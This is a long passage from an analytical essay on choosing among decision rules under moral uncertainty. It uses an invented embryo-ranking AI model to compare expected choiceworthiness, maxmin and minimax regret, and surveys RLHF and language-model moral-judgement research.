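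Maxmin over a credence range, which Van de Poel does not discuss, does fairly well by the same standard. In the embryo example, the designer could say that the restrictive view may be as likely as not, and that the expected value of a full ranking would then be zero. Critics would know which claims to dispute. Under minimax regret, the designer could cite the largest shortfall, but this would be awkward if the choice depended on an option nobody wanted. The smooth rule is the hardest to defend by this standard, because its choice may depend on whether *a* is 0.3 or 0.4, and no moral view gives a reason for either number.

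Van de Poel would rather have decision-makers consider the reasons from different moral theories together than apply weights once each theory has ranked the options. They should do this by adjusting their principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit. The reasons may all matter, even if no single theory is correct. Uncertainty can itself provide new reasons, for instance to choose a policy that is easy to revise or to look for another option. Decision-makers can also imagine how each decision might turn out and ask whether they could still defend it afterwards.

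This approach is good at finding options that a fixed table leaves out, such as paying for a genetic counsellor when a couple cannot afford one. It is less helpful when well-informed people still disagree after deliberating, though Van de Poel allows that formal methods may help at that stage. Outsiders may also not be able to tell how much each reason counted.

### Rules for choosing a rule

A designer who has weighed the arguments for and against caution can still reasonably doubt which rule to use. They might have 60 per cent confidence in MEC and 40 per cent in maxmin over the credence range. To act on that uncertainty, they need a second-level rule for combining the two, and they may be unsure about that rule too. A third-level rule would raise the same problem, as would every rule above it.

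A mathematical result shows that this regress can sometimes lead to a definite answer. The list of options must be finite, and the scores must measure how much better one option is than another, not just which is better. The scores must also be ordinary numbers, so no consideration can have absolute priority over all others. Under some further conditions, which are too weak to single out any particular rule, the scores at successive levels converge.

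An invented continuation of the embryo example shows how this can happen. MEC at the best guess gives Help a score of 4 and Qualified help 2.5. Maxmin over the range gives Help 0 and Qualified help 1.5. Suppose the designer is considering two ways of combining these scores, one with three quarters of the weight on MEC and the other with half. At each further level, the designer considers giving the bolder of the two previous combinations either three quarters or half of the weight.

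| Level | Scores for Help | Scores for Qualified help |
|---|---|---|
| Original rules | 0 and 4 | 1.5 and 2.5 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 2 and 2.25 |
| Third | 2.5 and 2.75 | 2.13 and 2.19 |
| Limit | 2.67 | 2.17 |

The gap between the scores shrinks by three quarters at each level, so the designer can choose Help without settling on one combination. The gap shrinks because each combination gives some weight to both scores below it. If at every level one candidate rule adopted the higher score and the other adopted the lower, Help's scores would stay at 0 and 4.

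Even when the scores converge, their limits depend on the weights chosen at the start. If the bolder score received a quarter or half of the weight at every level, instead of three quarters or half, the limits would be about 1.33 for Help and 1.83 for Qualified help, and the designer would then choose Qualified help. Someone still has to decide which higher-level rules to take seriously, and people who disagree about caution at the first level will probably disagree about it at higher levels too.

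A designer could also stop early and hold that an honest effort to deal with the uncertainty is enough. This suits people with limited time, but those who bear the consequences can still ask why the effort stopped where it did. However, the company cannot keep deliberating indefinitely, because its assistant will answer the couple in some way in the meantime. It can start with the policies that are in dispute. In the embryo example, these are Help and Qualified help for any designer who rejects worst-view maximin.

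## One answer or a whole policy: lotteries, learning and changes of plan

A couple who upload a report need one answer, while the company needs a policy that covers every couple until the next revision. Under MEC, if the scores for separate requests add up, the designer gets the same policy by applying the rule to each request or to all of them together. But the cautious rules can lead to different choices when applied to each request than when applied to the whole policy, because a policy can spread its failures across moral views in ways that a single answer cannot.

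### Drawing lots between policies

Worst-view maximin selects Decline, whose lowest score is 0. A company can raise the lowest score by having the assistant choose between options at random. If the assistant gives each couple Qualified help with probability 2/7 and declines with probability 5/7, the average score is 2/7 × 4 = 8/7 on the permissive view and 2/7 × (−1) + 5/7 × 2 = 8/7 on the restrictive view. Mixing helps because the two options do badly on different views.

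| Rule | Best single policy | Best lottery |
|---|---|---|
| MEC at 0.3 | Help, expected score 4 | no improvement |
| Worst-view maximin | Decline, lowest score 0 | Qualified help 2/7, Decline 5/7: lowest score 8/7 |
| Maxmin over credences from 0.1 to 0.5 | Qualified help, lowest expected score 1.5 | no improvement |
| Minimax regret across views | Qualified help, largest regret 6 | Help 1/5, Qualified help 4/5: largest regret 4.8 |
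| Minimax regret across the credence range | Help, largest regret 1.5 | Help 3/4, Qualified help 1/4: largest regret about 1.1 |
| Smooth rule with *a* at 0.35 | Help or Qualified help, sure score 2.4 | about half of each: sure score 2.6 |

Under MEC, a lottery never beats the best single option, because an average of several scores cannot be higher than the highest of them. Under maxmin over the range, a lottery could help in other cases, but it doesn't here. Qualified help has its worst result at a credence of 0.5, where it is already the best option, so mixing in any other option would lower the worst-case score.

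### Whether like couples may get different answers

With a separate draw for each couple, two couples with identical reports can get different treatment. Lotteries are a familiar way to share out scarce medical treatment, but a ranking is not scarce, because the assistant could give one to every couple. A couple it turns away would have to accept that they were refused a ranking because the company could not decide.

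On some moral views, this arbitrariness is wrong in itself, and the averages above leave that out. If every lottery loses more than 1.2 points on both views for this reason, drawing lots no longer helps under either worst-view maximin or minimax regret across views. Couples could also get around the lottery by asking again. If the AI drew lots afresh each time, a couple who asked five times would have an 81 per cent chance of getting Qualified help at least once, so the policy for persistent couples would in practice be closer to Qualified help.

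The company could instead hold a single draw and apply the result to everyone. That treats couples alike, but the 8/7 figure applies only before the draw. Afterwards the company has either Qualified help, with a lowest score of −1, or Decline, with a lowest score of 0. Worst-view maximin ranks a new draw above both, so a designer who kept following the rule would keep redrawing indefinitely.

### A hedge is not a safe option

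In the 2019 draft of *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt object to hedging of this kind. They criticise Nash bargaining, which evaluates an option only by its average score on each view. In their example, one option always scores 2 on one view and 1 on the other, while a second option leaves to chance which view gets the 2. Nash bargaining favours the second option because it averages 1.5 on both views, even though one view still ends up with 2 and the other with 1 whatever happens.

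They add that the method will accept a gamble that every view expects to end either extremely well or extremely badly as readily as an option that is safe on every view. So will all four rules in the form used here, because they also start from each view's average. Suppose an untested redesign of the assistant is equally likely to score 1,004 or −1,000 on both views. Its average is 2 on each, so all four rules treat it the same as a policy certain to score 2. Both maxmin rules would choose the redesign over Help, Qualified help and Decline, but MEC at 0.3 and minimax regret would not.

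A defender of maxmin can reply that a view's scores already include its attitude to risk. If the failure is a catastrophe on some view, its score on that view should be far below −1,000, which would lower the average. If the scores are right, the gamble is as good as a certain 2 on every view, so no view gives grounds for complaint. That seems correct, but it means these rules protect only against being wrong about morality, so a company that chose the redesign could not honestly call its policy safe.

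Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also doubt bargaining's implication that people who like to split a donation between two causes would be just as happy to toss a weighted coin for the whole sum. They consider the defence that if many donors each toss a coin, the total splits in the right proportions anyway. They reply that this solves a coordination problem, which should wait until the problem of moral uncertainty has an answer. An AI company with thousands of users is in the position of all the donors at once, so separate draws would reliably produce such a split, but the company would be dividing people into groups rather than dividing money.

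### Questions taken one at a time

As Jenny's case showed, bargaining can give different answers depending on whether a person settles two decisions together or separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this a problem of small worlds. Since nobody can plan for everything at once, they think a usable theory should give much the same answer under many ways of dividing up the decisions. MEC does this if the moral views agree that the questions are separable.

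The maxmin rules can fail this test too. Suppose the company must also decide whether to show everyone who uploads a genetic report a short account by disabled people of living with the conditions it covers. On the permissive view, this is unwelcome pressure and scores −2. On the restrictive view, it scores 5. Leaving the account out scores 0 on both.

| Combined policy | Permissive view | Restrictive view | Lowest score |
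|---|---|---|---|
| Decline, no account | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Decline, with the account | −2 | 7 | −2 |
| Qualified help, no account | 4 | −1 | −1 |
| Qualified help, with the account | 2 | 4 | 2 |

Combinations with Help have lower worst scores than any of these. Under worst-view maximin, a designer who takes the questions separately chooses Decline and leaves out the account. Taking them together, the designer chooses Qualified help with the account, which is better on both views. Applying the rule case by case therefore produces a pair of policies that nobody has reason to prefer. Under maxmin over the credence range, too, the designer adds the account only when considering both questions together.

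The smooth rule is also sensitive to scale. With *a* at 0.1, it chooses Help for a single couple. If the designer applies it to the total score for ten couples, every score is ten times as large. This has the same effect as raising *a* to 1, so the rule chooses Qualified help. The extra caution has a rationale, because the same moral view is correct for all ten couples, so a mistake about one would be repeated for the other nine. But a value of *a* has no meaning until the designer specifies how many requests it covers.

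An assistant that applied a cautious rule to each message separately would miss these trade-offs, so the designer should settle related questions together in advance. Someone still has to choose which questions to group, and the company should publish that choice along with the scores.

### Evidence that cannot settle the question

Before fixing a policy, a designer may want to gather evidence, such as by consulting an ethics panel. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) studies a similar problem in which the uncertainty is about facts. A policy maker must adopt a new policy or keep the old one, and the available data may not show which is better, however much of it there is. In the paper's main example, a government has estimates of the new policy's effect only from other countries, and the effect at home could differ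 from the effect in the most similar country by up to a known amount.

They prove that, under fairly general conditions, a policy maker who follows maximin can do no better than keep the old policy, whatever the data, because some possible state always remains in which the new policy is no improvement. The minimax regret choice does depend on the data, but once the possible gap between the two countries is more than about 1.25 times the standard error of the neighbour's estimate, no simple cut-off for adopting the policy is optimal. Under one optimal rule, nobody gets the policy if the estimate is very negative, everybody gets it if the estimate is very positive, and a random share of the population gets it in between, with the share equal to half when the estimate is zero.

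Infinitely many other rules have the same largest regret, and they can give different advice on the same data. Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend the one that randomises least often, since policy makers may think it unfair to treat similar people differently. They see little value in banning random choice, because a rule could get much the same effect by basing its decision on irrelevant details of the data. For example, an assistant could help only couples whose report number ended in 1 or 2.

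On the epistemic reading of credences, moral evidence has the same basic limitation, since even a very large panel measures only opinion. A company that treats refusal as the status quo and follows worst-view maximin will therefore refuse no matter what the panel reports. The threshold of 1.25 does not carry over, because it depends on a known limit to the gap between the evidence and the truth, which nobody can supply for ethics. The problem is milder on the compromise reading, where the designer wants to measure opinion.

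The choice of policy can also depend on when it is made. *Robust Bayes Treatment Choice with Partial Identification* (Aradillas Fernández, Montiel Olea and colleagues, 2024) compares two policy makers, one who plans a response to every possible result before seeing the data and one who waits for the result and then minimises the largest expected regret. The two always agree when they use a single prior probability distribution, but they generally disagree when they use a set of them, and either may then have to randomise. A designer who plans a response to the panel's report in advance may therefore end up with a different policy from one who reads the report first.

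### Reversing a plan

Ellsberg's three-colour urn, in which a third of the balls are red, shows how such a disagreement arises. A planner who follows maxmin must choose between bet C, which pays on red or yellow, and bet D, which pays on black or yellow. Before the bet pays out, the planner will learn whether the ball is yellow and may then switch bets.

| Bet | Lowest chance of winning at the start | Lowest chance after learning that the ball is not yellow |
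|---|---|---|
| C (red or yellow) | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| D (black or yellow) | 2/3 | 0 |

At the start the planner chooses D. Once yellow is ruled out, D pays only on black, and there may be no black balls at all, so the planner switches to C. The planner could have predicted from the start that they would switch if the ball was not yellow, and that is the only case in which the choice matters, because both bets win on yellow. Someone who uses a single probability and updates it by Bayes' rule never reverses their choice in this way.

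In *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008) argue that reversals like this make ambiguity aversion irrational. They call a choice rational if the person would not regret it after seeing it analyzed, and they think each way of coping with the reversal fails that test.

A naive planner, who does not foresee the switch, would pay a small fee for a chance to choose D, then switch to C, which was available for free. A planner who foresees the switch might refuse to find out whether the ball is yellow, or even pay not to know, to keep D.

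The planner could also protect the original plan by changing how they update, as the economists Eran Hanany and Peter Klibanoff propose. To stay with D after learning that the ball is not yellow, the planner has to discard every possibility in which fewer than 15 of the 90 balls are black, although the news gives no reason to do so. Al-Najjar and Weinstein show that updating this way lets money already spent affect later choices. In their example, a planner can pay $3 to make yellow a winning colour with a $10 prize. A planner who pays will bet on black after learning that the ball is not yellow, but one who finds the price too high and does not pay will bet on red after the same news. The remaining possibilities and prizes are the same in both cases. The only difference is the $3, which the planner who paid cannot recover whichever bet they make.

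Another response, from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, allows only sets of probabilities that cannot produce a reversal. In this urn, the set would have to include probabilities of 1/9 and 1 for red, although the planner knows that the probability is 1/3. Maxmin would then choose C from the start, so the planner becomes consistent, but only by ignoring the one thing it knows about the urn. Al-Najjar and Weinstein object more generally that a theory of rational choice should not exclude ordinary kinds of information because they cause problems for the theory.

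### Commitment and forward planning

The best-known reply is Siniscalchi's *Two out of three ain't bad*. A theory of choice over time can have any two of three features: it allows every attitude to ambiguity, it makes choices depend only on what is still possible, and it guarantees that people stick to their plans. Siniscalchi gives up the guarantee. The planner works out which plans they would actually carry out and chooses the best of those.

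On this account, a planner who refuses to learn whether the ball is yellow does so to commit to D, not out of dislike for information. If the planner could sign a binding agreement to keep D, learning the colour would do no harm, and in other problems it would help. Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept commitment as a defence against addiction or an opponent, but not against one's own way of thinking, which a person is free to change. Siniscalchi answers that if the planner has thought it over and still has both preferences, calling them embarrassing only expresses the critics' own taste.

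Siniscalchi shares their doubts about protecting a plan by discarding probabilities. In one of his examples, two planners learn the same thing about an urn. The one who has just missed a prize for yellow must treat the remaining odds as precisely known, while the one who never stood to win it may treat them as ambiguous. If ambiguity reflects how much a person knows, missing a prize should not change it.

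The defence based on commitment is stronger for an AI company than for a person at an urn. A company can publish a policy and promise to keep it until a fixed date, and users benefit from knowing what to expect. Refusing to learn is much harder to defend, because the couples and disabled people affected by the policy would have a fair complaint if the company avoided a study for fear of changing its mind.

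### When learning about morality is worth it

A designer who follows MEC will sometimes prefer not to learn which moral view is correct. In *The Value of Normative Information*, Russell (2021) imagines Rita, who can keep a sticker worth 32 or gamble it on a fair coin for a mug worth 96. She gives equal credence to expected utility theory, which favours gambling, and a risk-averse theory, which favours keeping the sticker. If she asks, an oracle will tell her which theory is correct. MEC averages the two theories' values, which gives 36 for gambling, 32 for keeping the sticker and 31 for asking the oracle.

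Asking the oracle scores badly because the score also includes each theory's evaluation of what Rita would do if that theory were false. Russell proposes counting each theory's evaluation only for the case in which that theory is correct. Asking the oracle then scores 40 and ranks first.

The embryo example has the same flaw and the same remedy. Suppose the credence in the restrictive view is 0.3, and an oracle would lead the assistant to Help if the permissive view is correct and to Decline if the restrictive view is. Plain MEC gives this plan about 3, below Help's 4, because it counts the restrictive view's low score for helping even in the case where that view is false. If each view's scores count only in the case where that view is correct, the plan scores 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6. A designer who uses MEC to decide whether more moral research is worthwhile should use this second calculation.

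Partial answers are more troublesome. Russell shows that, under some technical assumptions, a designer can always welcome partial moral information only if their rule ranks options by a sum with one term for each moral view. The corrected form of MEC does this, but maxmin and the smooth rule do not. A designer who follows either of those two will sometimes prefer not to hear a partial answer, like the planner who would rather not know about yellow.

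Even the corrected form of MEC has a drawback. Russell proves that if a risk-averse theory might be correct, nobody can always welcome both moral and factual information. In his example, Rico should decline a bet at the start but accept it after seeing how a coin landed, whichever way it fell, so he does better not to look. Russell finds the conflict puzzling and leaves open whether we should stop always welcoming moral information or stop always welcoming factual information.

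### A system that changes every few months

AI companies often revise their models and guidance, and each revision is a chance to learn something and change the policy. Some changes are correct. For example, MEC rightly switches from Help to Qualified help when the credence in the restrictive view rises above 0.4. The changes to avoid are those the designer could have predicted before the evidence arrived. They give users a policy that the company already expected to abandon, and they let anyone who controls the order in which the company receives evidence influence the outcome. The same thing can happen within one conversation if the assistant recalculates after every message and withdraws help it has just offered.

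Before commissioning a study, a designer can list its possible results and work out which policy the rule would rank first after each. If every result that matters would lead to the same change, the company should either make the change now or commit to keeping the current policy. The published policy could state when the next review will take place and which findings would alter it. Until that review, the system may follow a policy that the designer's own rule no longer ranks first, so the review should come soon where mistakes are serious. A company that can bind itself in this way has no excuse for avoiding the study, because under maxmin or the smooth rule, information cannot harm a planner who can commit to ignoring it.

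## Building the rule into an AI system and testing it

Once a company has chosen a policy to use until its next review, engineers have to get the system to follow it. There are three ways to use the decision rule. Designers can apply it themselves, as in the embryo example, and train the system on the resulting policy. They can also make the rule part of the training objective, or have the system apply it each time it answers.

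| Where the rule sits | What can fail | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Designers apply it, then train the policy | The system learns the training cases but not the policy behind them | It follows the policy on familiar requests and departs from it on new ones |
| Training optimises it | The objective tracks something other than moral views, or tracks some groups badly | The training score rises while people in a small group still dislike the answers |
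| The system applies it when answering | Its scores and credences change with the wording | Two versions of the same request get different treatment |

### Training a policy that designers have chosen

In the first arrangement, people do the weighing, and critics can inspect the table of scores. The weak point is translating the document into the system's behaviour. Suppose the designers choose Qualified help and train the assistant on a thousand conversations in which it ranks embryos for serious disease but not for height. If a couple then asks about a score for musical ability, or a clinic asks for a ranking of sperm donors, the outcome depends on how the assistant extends the policy, because its training covered neither request.

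Evidence is mixed on whether training of this kind carries over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., 2026) reports experiments in which an older Claude model was trained to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero. Training on documents explaining how Claude should act, and on stories about well-behaved AI systems, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. For the embryo assistant, this suggests that the training material should include the reasons for Qualified help as well as examples of it. But in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) warned in December that alignment training often fails to carry over, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only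 in narrow settings. A designer should therefore keep whole kinds of request, such as the donor ranking, out of training and use them as a test. Both reports come from Anthropic and concern its own models.

### Training on the lowest group reward

The second arrangement builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way to train chat models. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Ordinary RLHF pools everybody's comparisons. In 2024 Chakraborty and colleagues introduced a variant called MaxMin-RLHF, for raters whose preferences differ by group. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, describe its steps:

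1. Sort the raters into groups, using known membership or a clustering algorithm.
2. Fit a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. The larger the difference in reward between two responses, the likelier the group is to prefer the one with the higher reward.
3. Train the language model to raise the reward of whichever group has the lowest, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

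The third step maximises

min over groups *u* of {average reward for *u* − β × distance from the original model}

where β sets the size of the penalty. This has the same form as worst-view maximin, with groups of raters in place of moral views.

A group's size does not affect its importance in the third step, but it does affect the accuracy of the second. Each group's reward model learns only from that group's comparisons, so a group with a hundredth as much data as another has a margin of error roughly ten times as wide. Mukherjee and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments, in which a model writes film reviews for a majority that likes positive reviews and a minority that likes concise ones. As the minority's share of the data shrank, the reviews suited it less and fell well short of what a model given its true preferences could write. The minority came close to parity with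 the majority only when its share reached about 20 per cent.

As a remedy, Mukherjee and colleagues propose a reward model with a shared layer, which learns traits that matter to raters in general, and a separate set of weights for each group. All raters' comparisons help train the shared layer, so the model depends less on the minority's own data. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and short dialogues, the method beat MaxMin-RLHF by up to 20 per cent in win rate, and its advantage was clearest when the minority was small.

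How much pooling data would help with a moral dispute depends on which preferences the groups share. People who disagree about the moral status of an embryo probably all like clear and polite answers, and the system would learn that from pooled data. But it would still have to estimate the smaller group's opinion about embryos from that group's few comparisons.

### Worst-off raters are not worst-case moral views

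Training a system this way may not make it cautious about morality, because the group with the lowest reward need not correspond to any moral view. Suppose the raters for the embryo assistant are prospective parents, clinicians and disabled people. Each group contains people with different moral views, and their ratings also reflect tone, length and accuracy. If the clinicians have the lowest reward because the answers are too long, the training will shorten the answers. A moral view that none of the raters holds has no influence, however serious its objection, and the children who will be born cannot rate the answers.

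Like worst-view maximin, the method depends on level comparisons, which the ratings cannot support. Adding 5 to every reward in the clinicians' model would leave its predicted choices the same, but the clinicians might no longer be the worst-off group.

Mukherjee and colleagues also show that, in their setting, the group with the lowest reward is the one whose preferences, as represented by its reward model, are spread most evenly over the possible responses. This can happen because the group's members care little about the choice or contradict one another. Training might then concentrate on a group that is hard to satisfy while another group has a clear and serious complaint.

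Sorting raters by moral view instead of occupation would bring MaxMin-RLHF closer to worst-view maximin, at least on the compromise reading of credences. The designer could then ask people who hold each view to judge the finished system, since the reward model may have represented their views inaccurately.

### What ordinary preference training does with disagreement

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) show in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary RLHF on pooled ratings has the same expected effect on people's welfare as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. They assume that each person's preferences are a weighted sum of a response's features, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. A company that pooled all the ratings to get a fair average would therefore unintentionally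 be running a lottery between policies. If the only question were Help or Decline, and 70 per cent of the ratings favoured Help, the assistant would rank embryos for about seven couples in ten.

Picking raters at random takes little account of how much each person has at stake. If most people slightly prefer one answer and a few would suffer badly from it, the majority's answer usually wins. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that this can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare. They also examined the preferences of 2,387 people over language-model responses. Some of these people were worse off under ordinary RLHF than if the system had chosen between responses at random, and some were also worse off when the system maximised average welfare.

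Their alternative is to maximise average welfare while keeping everyone above a floor, which is equivalent to giving extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below it. Setting the floor as high as possible gives maxmin. Lower floors reduce average welfare less, and in these data the loss from higher floors was due to a small number of people. A floor on choiceworthiness makes the same compromise between MEC and maximin, but the floor here protects people's satisfaction, regardless of whether their moral views are plausible.

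Any such calculation depends on how strongly people feel, which comparisons alone may not reveal. Two people can both prefer A to B, one slightly and the other strongly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the resulting loss by dividing the welfare from the best fixed mix of responses by the welfare from the mix the system learned, so a value of 1 means no loss. Their method lets the system answer different groups differently. In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had an average value of 1.08 under this method, or roughly 93 per cent of the achievable welfare. Under Nash learning, which looks for a single mix that no other mix would beat on average, the value was 1.28, or roughly 78 per cent.

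Giving different users different answers works for coffee because people don't mind what others drink. It would not satisfy opponents of embryo selection, who object to what the assistant does for other couples.

### Weighing moral theories while the system acts

In the third arrangement, the system weighs the theories as it acts. In an early example, *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple agents in small grid worlds based on trolley problems. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward over time. Ecoffet and Lehman gave each moral theory its own reward function. For each available action, the agent learned how much choiceworthiness to expect under each theory, assuming its later actions would follow the compromise between theories rather than that theory's own advice.

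The simplest compromise is to use MEC's weighted sum as a single reward. That requires a common scale, so they tried two methods that do not need one.

The first, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend for or against actions, and multiplies the votes by the theory's credence. A separate learning agent represents each theory and tries to get the best result for it. These agents learned to vote tactically, putting their whole budgets behind actions their theories only slightly preferred, so a good compromise that no theory ranked first could not win. A theory with more at stake than usual also gained no extra influence. Training often failed to converge, and Ecoffet and Lehman worried that an agent might learn to steer the system into situations that would make its rivals use up their votes.

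The second method, variance voting, scales the theories to have equal variance, as MacAskill and colleagues propose, but does so across all the situations the agent meets. A theory therefore has more influence when more than usual is at stake for it. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* instead normalises over only the options in the current decision, because representative options are hard to choose, so a trivial preference can count for as much as a grave one. Variance voting was more sensitive than Nash voting to the addition of irrelevant actions, a weakness it shares with minimax regret.

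A designer who changed the credences would also have to retrain the agent, because the values it learned depend on the old compromise. Writing the reward functions is a larger obstacle for an assistant. This is manageable for a trolley problem on a grid, but nobody has a formula that detects contempt for disabled people in a conversation.

### Judging a plan by looking back from its outcomes

Hypothetical retrospection, a procedure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, is close to minimax regret. The decision-maker checks whether each choice would still seem defensible after each of its possible outcomes. *Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with a choice between an apple and a coin toss that might win a holiday in Hawaii. The procedure recommends the toss, because even someone who lost and got nothing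 would have made a sound choice, while someone who took the apple would have given up a good chance of something far better. Minimax regret would also count the lost apple as a small regret. Hansson avoids the word "regret" because people often regret things they could not have foreseen.

*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) turned this into a planning program that handles several moral theories. For each possible outcome of a plan, the program checks under each theory whether another plan could have led to a better outcome and also had better prospects from the start. If so, the outcome counts against the plan. The program adds up the probabilities of such outcomes across the theories and chooses the plan with the lowest total.

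In the worked example, Hal is a diabetic who has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla has some. In the simplest version, a delivery will arrive in two hours, and Hal has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour he waits. If he steals Carla's insulin, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, 15 per cent that only Hal dies, 15 per cent that only Carla dies and 10 per cent that both die. Suppose one theory is utilitarian and scores each death as −10, and another forbids all theft. Under the utilitarian theory, stealing has an expected utility of −5 and waiting −8.4. If each outcome counts once per theory, the totals are as follows.

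| Plan | Utilitarian objection | Objection to theft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.84 | 0 | 0.84 |
| Steal | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Hal should therefore wait, although he will probably die. The method counts only how likely an objection is, so it needs no common scale, but it also ignores how serious the objection is. The totals would be the same if the second theory forbade only walking on Carla's lawn.

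In the full experiment, the delivery was 200 minutes away and Hal had a 60 per cent chance of dying every ten minutes, so waiting meant almost certain death. With Hal's and Carla's lives ranked equally, the program chose theft, with a total of 0.109. Adding an equally ranked rule against theft raised the total to 0.237 but did not change the choice, probably because Hal often died before he could steal anything. With a rule that allowed theft with compensation, the total was 0.147. Kolker and colleagues treat this as a partial recovery, but in that run Carla's life also ranked below Hal's. Without any rule about theft, the same change in ranking had reduced the total from 0.109 to 0, so it may account for all of the recovery.

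Ranking one theory above another also makes the program much less flexible. When Carla's life ranked first, Hal had to stay at home because no risk to her was acceptable. The program's objections are at least easy to read, so a critic can see which theory counted against which outcome. But Kolker and colleagues expect the computation to grow exponentially and recommend the program only for small problems.

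### Letting a language model choose how to reason

A designer can put the rule in a language model's instructions. In *MET*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) gave small open models a list of 37 approaches to moral reasoning. Each model selected the approaches that seemed relevant to a dilemma, then reasoned with them. Three of the approaches loosely resemble decision rules.

| Approach | What it tells the model to do | Nearest decision rule |
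|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic moral uncertainty | judge how credible each theory is and pick the most probable answer | My Favourite Option |
| Optimisation | pick the action with the highest expected value | expected utility, or MEC if the values come from several moral views |
| Maximin reasoning | pick the action or principle with the least harmful outcome | maximin over outcomes, not over moral views |

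Each test dilemma came with a description of a character, and the model had to say whether that character would find an action acceptable. The character's stated priorities determined the right answer. In English, where the model had selected the probabilistic approach, including it in the instructions raised the accuracy score by 9.6 points out of 100. Maximin reasoning raised it by 4.9. In Korean and Chinese, the approaches to moral uncertainty lowered the score on average. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a Confucian emphasis on definite obligations, but the analysis covers only one model, which has 4 billion parameters.

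These gains show that the model became better at working out what a described person would accept, but they don't show that maximin leads to better policies. The selection step is also unreliable. Agreement between one model's selections across repeated runs was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and agreement between different models' selections was 0.26. Before further training, the model's reasoning in English used only about half of the approaches it had selected. An assistant free to choose its own rule might therefore apply maximin for one couple and expected value for the next, and its written reasoning might not show which rule it used.

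### Scores and credences from an unstable source

Even if the designer fixes the rule, a language model could supply the numbers. This is risky because models' moral judgements can change with the wording. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 personal disputes from a Reddit forum and asked four models who was at fault. They then changed how they presented the disputes and counted how often the verdict changed.

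| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same prompt again) | 4–13%, depending on the model |
| A trivial detail or a sentence | 7.5% |
| The narrator's point of view | 24.3% |
| Instructions moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| Explanation before the verdict instead of after | 22.8% |

Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54 per cent of the time when the story's content varied, compared with 9 per cent for verdicts that blamed only the other party. Verdicts on contested questions are likely to behave more like the no-fault verdicts. Models that reason at length before answering were no more consistent. The four models tested, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so current rates may be lower, but a designer would have to measure them.

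A model asked to stick to one moral theory can still contradict itself. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, asked three open models several questions about the same scenario from within one school of ethics. They translated the answers into formal logic and found contradictions in up to 78 per cent of the comparisons. The models were small, with 7 to 20 billion parameters, and the questions raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the differences may have been reasonable.

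Even modest instability can change the embryo assistant's policy. If rewording the prompt raises a model's credence in the restrictive view from 0.35 to 0.45, MEC switches from Help to Qualified help. Repeating the same prompt would not reveal this instability. GPT-4.1 changed its verdict in only 4 per cent of repeated runs, but in 39 per cent of cases when the instructions were moved to the system prompt. For setting the minimum width of a credence range, the spread across wordings is a better guide than the spread across repeated runs, though it misses any bias common to all the wordings.

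Worst-view maximin is especially sensitive to errors in the scores. Suppose an option's true score is 0 on each of ten equally credible views, and the model's estimate is equally likely to be 5 points too high or too low on each. The lowest estimate will almost certainly be −5, whereas the average will typically be off by only about 1.6 points. Adding more views makes it more likely that the lowest score is the result of an estimation error.

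Models are more dependable at listing considerations. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) had models write marking schemes for analyses of moral dilemmas and compared them with schemes written by philosophers. Three frontier models' schemes covered 83.6 to 89.0 per cent of the content of the philosophers' schemes. However, another model assessed the coverage, and a long scheme can earn credit for including points even if it gives them the wrong weight. It would still be sensible to use models to suggest options and moral views that the designers have missed, and to leave the scores and credences to people who can defend them.

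### A test procedure

The designer can run four tests before releasing the system. The last column gives the results for the embryo example, where maxmin over credences from 0.1 to 0.5 selects Qualified help.

| Test | What to change | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases | the wording, narrator, language and position of the instructions | depends on the finished system |
| Wider credence ranges | one end of the range at a time | the choice holds while the top is between 0.4 and 0.76; lowering the bottom makes no difference |
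| Added options | add Dissuade, then remove each rejected option in turn | the choice holds |
| Rescaled views | multiply the restrictive scores, then separately add a constant to them | the choice holds for multipliers from about 0.67 to 2.86, and until the constant exceeds 8.75 |

If designers apply the rule themselves, they can run the last three tests on paper before any training. If the system applies the rule when it answers, they have to run all four tests on the system itself and record the scores and credences it uses each time.

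For the paraphrase test, the designers should first repeat each request unchanged to measure the system's ordinary variation. If rewording changes the policy more often than repetition does, the system is responding to differences in wording that the policy treats as irrelevant. The requests should include kinds left out of training, such as the sperm donor case. Failing this test calls for different training, whereas failing any of the other three means the designers have not yet justified their choice of policy.

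## Content moderation: a worked case

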